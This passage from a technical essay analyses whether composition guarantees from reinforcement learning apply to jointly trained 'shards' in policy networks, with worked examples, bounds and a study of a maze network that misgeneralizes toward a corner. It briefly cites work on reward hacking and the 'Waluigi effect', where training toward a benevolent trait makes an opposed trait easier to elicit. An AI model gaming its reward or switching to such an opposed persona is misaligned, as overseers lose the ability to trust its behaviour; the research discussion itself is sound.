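Once every part has an implied reward, the premise that each part is separately optimal is always true, so the theorems' conclusions hold for the implied rewards. The two compromise parts, (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), have implied rewards that add up to 1 for Left, 1 for Right and −1 for Wait. Waiting is worth $-1+0.9=-0.1$ under this total, which the agent never receives. Nemecek and Parr's upper bound requires the parts' summed score for Wait, 0.8, to be at least −0.1, and it is. The bound fails for the reward the agent was trained on, A plus B, because waiting is then worth 0.9, which is more than 0.8.

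If both goals always appear together in training, the implied rewards are even less informative, because they depend on how training splits the total. For the pair (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0), the implied rewards for Wait add up to −0.9. For the pair (7, −3, 0) and (−6, 4, 0.9), which has the same total, they add up to −9. In both cases, the total's implied rewards are 1 for Left, 1 for Right and 0 for Wait, which are the rewards the environment gives. The parts' implied rewards don't add up to the total's because the formula subtracts each part's own best next score. In the second pair those best scores are 7 and 4, although the total never exceeds 1.

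### A shared basis always exists too

Theorem 2 of *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* also requires all the rewards to be weighted sums of the same features. That premise is just as easy to satisfy. The paper calls writing rewards this way "not restrictive", since a reward can itself be one of the features. For ten parts, the ten implied rewards can serve as the features, and each part then has a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on the others.

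The premise therefore rules something out only if the basis is small. The features A and B can express every reward that depends only on how much A and B the agent collects, but not the compromise part's penalty for waiting. Adding a third feature that records whether the agent has just waited solves this, and the part's weights become (1, 0, −0.5). But a problem with one state and three actions can have only three independent features, so this basis can express every possible reward and the premise rules nothing out.

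A large basis also makes the guarantee less useful. Theorem 2's bound depends on the distance between weights. If every reward is its own feature, the weights of any two parts are $\sqrt 2$ apart, whether their rewards are nearly identical or opposed. Barreto and colleagues ask how to choose features so that tasks with similar weights also have similar policies.

A single training reward doesn't determine which features an agent has, or how many, because it supplies only one weight vector. An agent that receives 1 for Left and 1 for Right could have the features $A$ and $B$ with weights (1, 1), a single feature equal to the reward with a weight of 1, or $A+B$ and $A-B$ with weights (1, 0). With many rewards, one can make a table with a row for each transition and a column for each reward, then count the linearly independent columns. If a hundred rewards are all linear combinations of four,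 four features are enough, though there are still many equivalent ways to choose them.

Methods that learn features rely on this. In Barreto and colleagues' four-room experiment, one version of the agent learned its features from data collected during the first 20 tasks and received no credit for reward during that time. Afterwards it reached good performance faster than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from at every step.

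Some learners with a single reward system may come close to having many tasks. Barreto and colleagues mention that the value of food and water to an animal depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. If its reward system follows those changes, the animal experiences many weightings of the same two features. Xu points out that developers rarely train leading language models on one reward, and instead combine reward models for mathematics, code, safety and other domains. Those reward models are natural candidates for features. But if each applies only to its own kind of prompt, the language model still receives one reward for each state and action, and the mathematics reward model never scores its safety answers.

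### A description that fits everything

The objection is that a premise true of every agent can't help predict what any particular agent will do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal for some reward. One such reward is 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy for that reward.

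Suppose an accident of training left a part with the scores (0, 0, 1), so that it always favours Wait, like the useless twitch in shard theory. Its implied reward is 0 for Left, 0 for Right and $1-0.9=0.1$ for Wait. An agent that received 0.1 for every wait would wait forever and collect a discounted total of 1. The part is therefore optimal for this reward, but someone who already knows the scores learns nothing from that.

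Supporters of the implied-reward argument can reply that some rewards explain behaviour. Knowing that a person wants juice helps predict what they will do in a kitchen they have never been in. An implied reward would explain behaviour in this way if it were simple, stayed the same when the environment's dynamics changed, and predicted behaviour in new contexts. Whether a part's implied reward meets these conditions depends partly on how much we can infer about a reward from the part's scores.

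### Which rewards behaviour can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward leave observations such as action values or policies unchanged. A full set of action values determines the expected reward of every action. A softmax policy gives less information, because it leaves one number undetermined in each state. A deterministic optimal policy gives even less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

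Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a given softmax policy:

$$r_f(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(s')\right]$$

Here $f$ can be almost any function of the state. They then use a least-squares criterion to pick one reward from this set, and say that this selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. In the waiting example, $f$ reduces to one constant, $c$, because the value after the episode ends is fixed at zero. Adding $c$ to all three of a part's scores adds $c$ to its implied rewards for Left and Right and $0.1c$ to its implied reward for Wait. With $c=5$, the compromise part's implied reward is 6 for Left, 5 for Right and 0 for Wait. This removes the penalty for waiting but makes B appear almost as rewarding as A.

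Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant by watching someone pursue it, with a bonus for randomness, under two different discounts or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem with two or three experts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an observer can't rule out a changed reward if a function like $f$ for one environment and another for the second change the reward in the same way.

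Suppose the discount in the waiting example drops from 0.9 to 0.5. (This affects the values in the same way as making Wait end the episode without reward four times in nine.) A part that is optimal for A now has the scores (1, 0, 0.5). The rewards that fit its behaviour have the form $(1+c,\ c,\ 0.1c)$ at the old discount and $(1+d,\ d,\ 0.5d)$ at the new one. These agree only if $c$ and $d$ are both zero, so A is the only reward that fits at both discounts.

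Rewards that may depend on the next state create a further difficulty. In the waiting example, Wait always leads back to the same state, so the part's scores don't limit the reward for waiting and ending up somewhere else, as might happen in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for rewards of this kind. Wherever the dynamics have changed, one can pick any expected payoff in the new environment and find a reward that gives it while fitting all the old values perfectly.

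### What would give an implied reward content

Four parts show how the conditions work. The first is optimal for A at each discount. The compromise part keeps its scores at the lower discount because they still lead to correct choices. The correction part, (0, 1, 0), comes from training in which B never appears without A, and training at the lower discount produces the same scores. The twitch arose by accident and doesn't depend on the discount.

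| Part | Scores | Implied reward, discount 0.9 | Implied reward, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for A | (1, 0, 0.9), then (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Compromise | (1, 0, 0.4) | (1, 0, −0.5) | (1, 0, −0.1) |
| Correction | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −0.9) | (0, 1, −0.5) |
| Twitch | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

**The implied reward stays the same when the dynamics change.** As the table stands, only the first part passes. But the free constant offers a way around this condition. Subtracting each part's best score from all its scores makes the best value in the state zero. The next state then never matters, so the implied reward equals these shifted scores for any discount and any dynamics. For the compromise part it is (0, −1, −0.6). With a bonus for randomness, the same thing happens when $f$ is zero in Belomestny and colleagues' formula, which leaves $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid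 s)$. Any habit that never changes is therefore optimal everywhere for a reward for following it. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, whose theorem recovers exactly that reward. But an unchanging implied reward is evidence of a goal only if the reward is also simpler than the habit.

**The implied reward is simple.** One crude measure of simplicity is the number of actions with a nonzero reward. Reward A has one. The compromise part's reward has at least two whatever constant we add, because its three entries are all different and a constant can make only one of them zero. The twitch's reward can have just one at each discount, but a different one each time, and the reward that fits it at both discounts, (−1, −1, 0), has two. So of the four parts, only the one that is optimal for A has a reward that stays the same and has a single nonzero entry. The gap between one and two is small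 because the example has a single state. In an environment with a million states, a reward for following a habit may need an entry for each state, while a reward for juice needs only a way to recognize juice.

**The implied reward predicts behaviour in new contexts.** Suppose something blocks Left, so that only Right and Wait remain. Under the compromise part's implied reward, taking Right at once is worth $c$ and waiting forever is worth $c-5$, so an agent that pursued this reward would take Right whatever the value of $c$. But the part itself favours Wait, scoring it 0.4 against 0 for Right, so the prediction is wrong. Under reward A, Right and Wait are equally good when Left is blocked, so the part that is optimal for A can't fail this test, and passing it is little evidence that A describes the part. Xu proves that when two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can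 switch a deterministic optimal policy from one to the other, whereas a bonus for randomness makes behaviour change gradually. A new context is therefore a useful test when the candidate reward clearly favours one action.

A frozen table of values can fail the last condition even if it was trained separately. When Left disappears, nothing recalculates the other entries, so a part trained on a real reward may also act on outdated values. Composition theorems don't need parts that adapt, since they assume that the environment stays the same. Failing this condition is evidence against the claim that a part pursues its implied reward, but it doesn't prove that the part never had a reward of its own.

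### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Several measures of goal-directedness compare an explanation in terms of a reward with one that does without it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. For a utility function $U$, their measure is

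$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. Each $\hat\pi$ is the most random policy that achieves some particular level of expected utility. In the decision problems considered here, these are softmax policies that are optimal for $U$ at different temperatures. The measure is the amount by which the best of them predicts the agent's actions better than a uniform guess.

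In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves based on a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and an agent scores zero for any utility it can't affect.

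The measure can also take the best score over a class of utility functions, and the result then depends heavily on which functions the class contains. A policy gets the maximum score for a utility function if it is the only optimal policy for that function. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward, so if the class contained all rewards, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, even a policy that always waits.

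One remedy is to favour simple rewards. MacDermott and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Orseau and others that gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and calculates how likely a system is to be an "agent" rather than "just a device". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) samples rewards that are nonzero in only some states or transitions and examines which policies are optimal for them. The basic method counts only policies that are exactly optimal, which would exclude almost every trained network. The paper therefore proposes also counting policies within a randomly chosen distance of the optimum.

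But a high score on such a measure isn't enough for the composition theorems to apply. Acting alone at a temperature of 0.1, the compromise part takes Left 99.75% of the time and almost always waits otherwise. An agent that is optimal for A at a temperature of about 0.017 does nearly the same. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows any temperature, so the part would score as almost entirely directed at A. But the part's logits are (10, 0, 4), while the agent's are about (60, 0, 54). The gap between Left and Right is 10 for the part and about 60 for the agent, so adding the same logits from another part to each can produce completely different policies.

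## Which guarantees hold for parts that were never optimized on their own?

Any influence is optimal for the reward it implies, so the theorems' premises are easy to satisfy. To be useful, a guarantee must also apply to the trained agent and its training reward. The GPI guarantee, when used with influences, applies to a different agent, and the bound on averaged soft Q-functions is for a different reward. A bound based on the Bellman residual does use the training reward, but it is reliably informative only about the whole network.

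### GPI with influences as policies

Setting every gate but one to zero leaves a policy that follows a single influence. GPI's first theorem holds for any policies, including these. An engineer could estimate each policy's action values under the training reward and build an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate under any of them. Apart from estimation error, that agent would do at least as well as any influence acting alone.

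The trained network differs from that agent because it adds scores instead of comparing returns. Policy-gradient training gives it no estimate of the return each influence would produce alone. If the method also trains a value network, as soft actor-critic does, that network estimates the returns of the joint policy. A large network could learn to make the comparison internally, but nobody has shown that one does.

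At a temperature of 0.1, joint training gave the first compromise part logits of about (4.3, 0, 2.3) for Left, Right and Wait, and gave the second the same logits with Left and Right swapped. When both goals are present, either part acting alone waits 12% of the time and collects about 0.99. A GPI agent built from the two parts would collect at least that much. The network that adds their logits waits 41% of the time and collects 0.93, so GPI's guarantee doesn't hold for it. The network still does better than either part on the objective it was trained on, which includes a bonus for randomness. With that bonus, it is worth 1.11 and each part alone is worth 1.03.

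GPI can also guarantee far less than the network achieves. Suppose a corridor has two junctions, and at each one the agent can go straight, left or right. Going straight twice earns 1, and any turn ends the episode with nothing. At both junctions, part 1 scores these actions (2, 3, 0) and part 2 scores them (2, 0, 3). The sum is (4, 3, 3), so the network goes straight twice and earns 0.9 after discounting. Each part alone would turn at either junction, so it earns nothing and its re-evaluated values at the first junction are all 0. The GPI agent may therefore turn there too, and the theorem only guarantees a return of at least 0. Joint training can produce influences like these, which are useful only together.

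### Averaging implied rewards

Haarnoja and colleagues prove a bound for averaged soft Q-functions that requires each part to be optimal for some reward, which can be one implied by the part itself. The bound then compares the combined agent with the optimal agent for the average of these implied rewards, which may be very different from any reward the environment gives.

A gated sum with gates of 1 adds the parts' logits, which is the same as doubling each part's logits and then averaging them. After doubling, part 1 has the soft Q-function (0.86, 0, 0.46), and its implied reward is 0.86 for Left, 0 for Right and −0.32 for Wait. Averaging this with part 2's implied reward gives (0.43, 0.43, −0.32). The best soft agent for that averaged reward would wait less than 3% of the time, compared with the network's 41%. Waiting is worth 0.14 under this reward, within the bound's range of −5.1 to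 0.46, but none of these numbers is about A plus B.

The bound also depends on how training divides the total. If A and B always appear together and both parts start at zero, the parts end up identical, so their policies don't diverge and the bound is exact. The average implied reward is then the training reward, apart from the constant that behaviour can't identify. But in this case the theorem is only averaging a function with itself. If the same total is instead split into (7, −3, 0) and (−6, 4, 0.9), the agent behaves the same way, but the error that the bound allows for Wait grows to about 180.

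### Bounds from any function

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, prove a bound that makes no assumption about where a function came from. Let $Q$ be any bounded function of state and action, and let $V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ be its soft maximum. The Bellman residual is

$$\Delta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-Q(s,a)$$

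where $r$ is the reward that the environment actually pays. Let $L(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)$, which is the value after one step of lookahead. Theorem 4.1 limits how far the optimal soft values for that reward can be from $L$:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\inf\Delta\;\le\;Q^*(s,a)-L(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sup\Delta$$

Here $\inf\Delta$ and $\sup\Delta$ are the smallest and largest residuals over all states and actions. (Adamczyk and colleagues define $V$ with an average over a default policy instead of a sum, but the argument is the same.)

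The upper bound follows from starting with $Q$ and repeatedly looking one step further ahead. The first step gives $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which exceeds $Q$ by at most $\sup\Delta$. The second step adds at most $\gamma\sup\Delta$, because any change in the next state's value is discounted by $\gamma$, and the third adds at most $\gamma^2\sup\Delta$. The additions after the first step sum to at most $\gamma\sup\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The lower bound follows in the same way.

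The residual is also the training reward minus the implied reward of $Q$. For the compromise part (1, 0, 0.4), with the ordinary maximum, the implied reward is (1, 0, −0.5) and the training reward is (1, 1, 0), so the residual is (0, 1, 0.5). The implied reward can therefore be used to measure how far a function is from optimal for the reward of interest. Adamczyk and colleagues base their proof on Cao and colleagues' result that any function is optimal for some reward.

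The same argument works without the randomness bonus if an ordinary maximum replaces the soft one. Adamczyk and colleagues state a separate bound for that case, Theorem 4.9, which has the same form but uses an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value in place of $Q(s,a)$. Its residual is therefore $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$. The table applies both bounds to Wait, whose true value under A plus B is 0.9. The second bound uses each function's best score as $V$ and treats a finished episode as a state with a value and residual of zero.

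| Function tested | Scores | Theorem 4.1 with an ordinary maximum | Theorem 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate optima | (1, 1, 1.8) | 0 to 1.62 | −5.58 to 1.62 |
| Correct total | (1, 1, 0.9) | 0.9 exactly | 0 to 0.9 |
| Sum of compromise parts | (1, 1, 0.8) | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.9 |
| One compromise part | (1, 0, 0.4) | 0.9 to 9.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
| One part of a split correct total | (7, −3, 0) | −47.7 to 63 | −47.7 to 6.3 |

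Small residuals can leave wide intervals because dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies them by ten. The sum of separate optima has a residual of −0.18 for Wait and 0 for the other actions, but its first interval is 1.62 wide.

For the single compromise part, the first bound gives an upper limit of 9.9, which is nearly useless because no agent can collect more than 1. The limit is this high because the part's score for Right is 0 while the summed reward for it is 1, which leaves a residual of 1. The second bound is much better, and together the two bounds give exactly 0.9, but only because the part's best score happens to equal the true value of the state. For the last part in the table, the two bounds together leave a range from −47.7 to 6.3, although its sum with (−6, 4, 0.9) is exact. Joint training can reduce the total's residual while leaving the parts' residuals arbitrarily large, so training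 can be expected to tighten only the guarantee for the total.

Even the total needs adjusting if it comes from a policy network, because its logits are determined only up to a constant in each state. Adding 1 to every score of the correct total widens both intervals for Wait to between −7.2 and 1.8. In a related result for a fixed policy, *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that the error in a value estimate is at most the largest residual divided by $1-\gamma$, and that adding a constant to the correct values produces an error of exactly this size. Choosing the right constants requires the value of each state, which a policy network doesn't provide but a separate value network can estimate.

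Another result limits the reward lost by acting on a poor estimate. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) gives the bound

$$\lVert v_*-v_{\pi}\rVert\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\lVert T_*v-v\rVert$$

where $v$ is the estimated state value, $T_*v$ is the value after one step of lookahead, $\pi$ is the policy that acts greedily on $v$, and $C$ is a constant. For the sum of separate optima, $v$ is 1.8 and lookahead gives 1.62, so the bound is $1.8C$, while the agent actually loses 1. For the compromise parts, $v$ is 1, lookahead leaves it unchanged, and the greedy agent loses nothing. But acting greedily on $v$ means looking ahead with the real reward, whereas a policy network just uses its logits.

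### From bounds to corrections

Both of Adamczyk and colleagues' theorems require the extreme residuals over every state and action, which nobody can compute for a large network. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that uses samples. Finding the extremes to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state and action space. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten dimensions, that is ten billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

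Both papers take the extremes over a batch of recent experience and use the bounds to clip value estimates during training. In mazes, where values were stored in tables, clipping made learning converge faster across different maze sizes and levels of randomness. In the 2023 paper's experiments on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, clipping made learning faster and more stable over 20 random starts. These experiments used functions trained as value estimates, so they don't show how large the residuals of a policy network's logits would be.

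The 2023 paper also gives a tighter lower bound for environments with an action that leaves the state unchanged, such as waiting. The waiting example shows that this bound is wrong. For the scores (1, 1, 0.8) at a low temperature, it gives a lower bound of nearly 1.8 on the value of waiting, although the true value is about 0.9. The proof assumes that a policy that always repeats one action incurs no penalty for departing from the default policy, which is true only if the default policy always takes that action too. Theorem 4.1 doesn't depend on this assumption.

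Another of their theorems shows how to repair a bad combination. Let $f$ be any rule for combining parts, and let $V_f(s)$ be the highest combined score in state $s$. The optimal value for the new task is then $V_f(s)+K^*(s,a)$, where $K^*$ is the optimal value function for the corrective reward

$$\kappa(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_f(s')]-V_f(s)$$

For the sum of separate optima, $V_f$ is 1.8, so $\kappa$ is −0.8 for both Left and Right, and −0.18 for Wait. An agent that waits once and then goes Left gets $-0.18+0.9\times(-0.8)=-0.9$. Adding this to 1.8 gives 0.9, the correct value of waiting. The theorem is stated for parts that are optimal for their own tasks, but the proof works for any function, including a sum of jointly trained influences. However, computing $K^*$ means solving another decision problem on the same states and actions, which may be as hard as learning the new task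 from scratch.

### Pooling probability distributions

Some frameworks don't start from separately optimal parts at all. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define a subagent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of outcomes. Subagents combine by logarithmic pooling:

$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},\qquad \beta_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\beta_i=1$$

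This is a gated sum of logits, like Peng and colleagues' product of primitives, but here the gates add up to 1. The framework therefore covers any network whose final logits are a sum, and it makes no assumption about how the parts were trained.

Subagent $i$'s utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, the log probability it assigns to $o$. It benefits from the pool if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow $P$ than when they follow $P_i$. Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents with different beliefs can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, every member can benefit in some groups, but in others no positive weights make this possible. A linear average of the distributions can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Lee and colleagues compare linear averaging to choosing a dictator at random, since each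 subagent decides the outcome with a fixed probability. In the game-theoretic shard model, drawing one shard according to its share of the bids has the same effect.

In the waiting example, however, two parts can both benefit from a pool that makes the agent much worse. Suppose part 1 chooses Wait with probability 0.65, Left with probability 0.3499 and Right with probability 0.0001, and part 2 does the same with Left and Right swapped. With equal weights, the pool chooses Wait 98.2% of the time. The expected log probability that each part assigns to the agent's action rises from −0.65 to −0.51, because Wait is each part's most likely action and the pool makes it more likely. But on A plus B, the agent would collect 0.84 by following either part alone, and it collects only 0.15 by following the pool.

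Lee and colleagues justify their choice of utility by noting that language models train almost entirely on predicting text, which maximizes log probability. That justification doesn't apply to a policy that learned from reward. Their analysis also covers only a single time step, so it has no term for what happens after waiting.

Other results in the paper are useful for shards even without this notion of utility. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents that pool back to it exactly. Such a split is therefore no evidence that the network contains those parts, and they say that their subagents need not correspond to identifiable circuits. They also prove that when a subagent benefits from a pool, the smaller subagents that make it up may not.

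They also analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model towards a desirable trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. In their model, if the weight on a benevolent component rises and the pooled distribution changes little enough, the weight on some opposed component must also rise, unless the weights on components aligned with the benevolent one fall. This constrains gates without requiring the parts to be optimal for anything. But most of the result follows from the assumption that the output barely changes, since something has to cancel the benevolent component's extra influence.

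### Auctions with designed incentives

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, also give a guarantee for the whole agent, but they design a separate incentive for each part. Each part, which they call a primitive, performs one action, and in every state the primitives bid for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid. It receives the environment's reward plus the discounted winning bid in the next state, as though it had bought the current state and sold the next one. If primitive $i$ wins with bids $b$, its profit is

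$$r(s,a_i)+\gamma\max_k b_k(s')-\max_{j\ne i}b_j(s)$$

Chang and colleagues prove that when every primitive bids the whole agent's optimal action value, the bids form a Nash equilibrium, so no primitive can gain by changing only its own bid. In the waiting example these bids are 1 for Left, 1 for Right and 0.9 for Wait. If Wait raised its bid and won, it would pay 1 and receive $0.9\times 1$, a loss of 0.1. The sum of separate optima overvalued Wait by counting two future payoffs, but in the auction only one primitive buys the next state.

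There are also bad equilibria. If Wait bids 100, it wins at a price of 1 and then collects $0.9\times 100=90$ from its own next bid. It appears to profit by 89 at every step while the agent waits forever. Left and Right can't profitably outbid it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and their remedy is two copies of every primitive. If the second copy of Wait bids the 90 that winning is worth, the first copy's profit disappears. If both copies keep bidding what winning was last worth, their bids fall by 10% each time until Left and Right win.

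In experiments by Chang and colleagues, only agents with duplicate primitives found the optimal policy in a simple chain of states. In another test, the agent chose among pre-trained skills to reach a green goal in a two-room world, and the researchers then moved the reward to a blue goal. The auction agent adapted significantly faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed. Chang and colleagues suggest that local incentives let the parts learn more independently, but they call this evidence suggestive.

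The theorem proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it. It also requires each part to have its own profit to maximize, which the parts of an ordinary policy network don't have. Chang and colleagues give the weights of a network trained by backpropagation as an example of components with no local optimization problem. Policy gradient also has no equivalent of the auction's payment for displacing another bidder. So the auction's guarantee doesn't apply to shards, even though shard theorists also speak of bids.

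### Do shards need foresight?

A shard theorist can reply that most of this holds shards to too high a standard. The juice-shard can be a habit that makes no forecast, so its bids need not satisfy a Bellman equation. This is a fair defence of shard theory, but under it, guarantees that require the parts to be value functions no longer apply.

Some formal versions of shard theory give shards foresight. Udell treats them as terms of a utility function. Udell and Noosphere89 write that the shards in a large network may be sophisticated enough to model as players in negotiation games, and *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* explores a similar approach. A negotiating shard needs foresight because it has to compare an agreement with what would happen without it, which depends on what the other shards will do later.

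Suppose one shard in the waiting example values only A, the other values only B, and they can agree either to wait or to toss a fair coin between Left and Right. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each. If each shard expects to control the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 to both. They agree to wait, and because they face the same choice at the next step, they wait again. If they expect a coin toss at the next step, waiting is worth only 0.45, so they toss the coin now. Whether negotiation helps therefore depends on whether the shards forecast the joint policy or what each would do if it controlled the agent alone.

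## Do trained networks contain separable influences that add up?

Every guarantee so far applies to an agent whose decision is already divided into parts. A trained policy network doesn't come with its parts labeled, and writing its logits as a sum doesn't show that it has separate parts, since infinitely many sums give the same total. Researchers therefore look for parts by changing something inside a network and observing how its behavior changes. Two influences are separable if a researcher can change one without changing the other. They add up if the effect of changing both equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

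### Testing for addition

In a gated sum, the logits add up but the probabilities don't. The jointly trained agent from the waiting example shows how much this matters. At a temperature of 0.1, with both goals present, setting gates to zero has these effects:

| Intervention | Logits for Left, Right and Wait | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.3, 4.3, 4.6) | 41% |
| Remove part 1 | (0, 4.3, 2.3) | 12% |
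| Remove part 2 | (4.3, 0, 2.3) | 12% |
| Remove both | (0, 0, 0) | 33% |

Removing either part lowers the chance of waiting by 29 percentage points. If these effects added, removing both parts would lower it by 58 points, to −17%. But the changes in the logits add exactly. Most of the experiments below report probabilities or success rates, which can show that two influences act at the same time but not precisely whether they add.

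### A network that learned to find cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, is the study closest to shard theory. Its subject was a 3.5-million-parameter network that receives a picture of a maze and chooses among five actions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by policy gradient for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

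During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. These two habits almost always led to the same moves in training, much like the case in which A and B always appear together, so the reward did little to determine how strongly each one influenced the network's decisions.

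Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15. The networks with the two smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right corner at all. Blocking would produce this result, since a network that can rely on the corner has little left to learn from the cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't set out to test that explanation, however.

They did test whether the 5×5 network's choices depend on context. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at what they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from both the number of steps and the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. The network was less likely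 to go to the cheese when any of these was larger.

The third distance, measured in a straight line, bears on whether the cheese influence could be an optimal value. The discounted value of reaching cheese depends on the number of steps, so the straight-line distance shouldn't matter once the steps are known. Yet cheese that is close by but behind a long wall seems to attract the network more than an optimal value would predict. The evidence is weak, though. Leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and when Mini and colleagues fitted the same regression to 13 of the networks, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

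### Finding and steering the cheese channels

A convolutional network like this one processes an image through many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, laid out roughly like the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels visually and found 11 that track the position of the cheese.

To check this, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with ones from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The result was less clear in a second test, which averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Replacing the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88%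 when it was the same, compared with 0.5 to 0.6% for 11 channels chosen at random. So the channels probably carry other information too, although the researchers suggest they may simply have picked channels with a large effect on the policy.

The researchers could also redirect the network. Setting one activation in one channel to 5.5 often sent it to the corresponding place in the maze, though sometimes it didn't go there, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels by a smaller amount. At those probabilities per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either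 edit, so the network must have other ways of seeking cheese outside the 11 channels. Setting the gate of "the cheese influence" to zero would require finding those as well.

Mini and colleagues also tried adding and subtracting steering vectors, which are fixed patterns of activations. They computed a cheese vector as the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. They computed a top-right vector in a similar way, from a version of the maze with a path further into the corner. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. If the logits responded linearly to a vector, adding and subtracting it would move them by equal amounts in opposite directions.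 Probabilities near 0 or 1 could hide part of such a change, but the asymmetry still doesn't fit a simple sum well.

Mini and colleagues also applied both vectors at once. In an example maze, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector made the network ignore the cheese and go further into the corner, and they were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere destructively. This is encouraging for shard theory, but the evidence is qualitative, and both changes favour the corner, so the example doesn't show what happens when two influences conflict. The study also didn't compare either influence with the optimal value for a reward or check whether any composition bound held. It supports the claim that one reward can produce several context-dependent goals, which the network represents redundantly.

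### Wanting cheese or seeing it

The two alternatives to shards mentioned in the first section come from Beren Millidge's 2022 post *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*. One is a network that divides up perception rather than action, and the other is one big circuit with no separable parts.

The evidence Millidge could cite was mixed. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and each feature depends on many features below it. This favours one big circuit, although some branches of the network specialize. In transformers, the networks behind language models, researchers had isolated circuits for particular tasks, such as working out which name completes a sentence. Millidge suggested that transformers might be more modular because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Neither kind of network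 had learned from reward, and he knew of almost no studies of what happens inside large policy-gradient networks.

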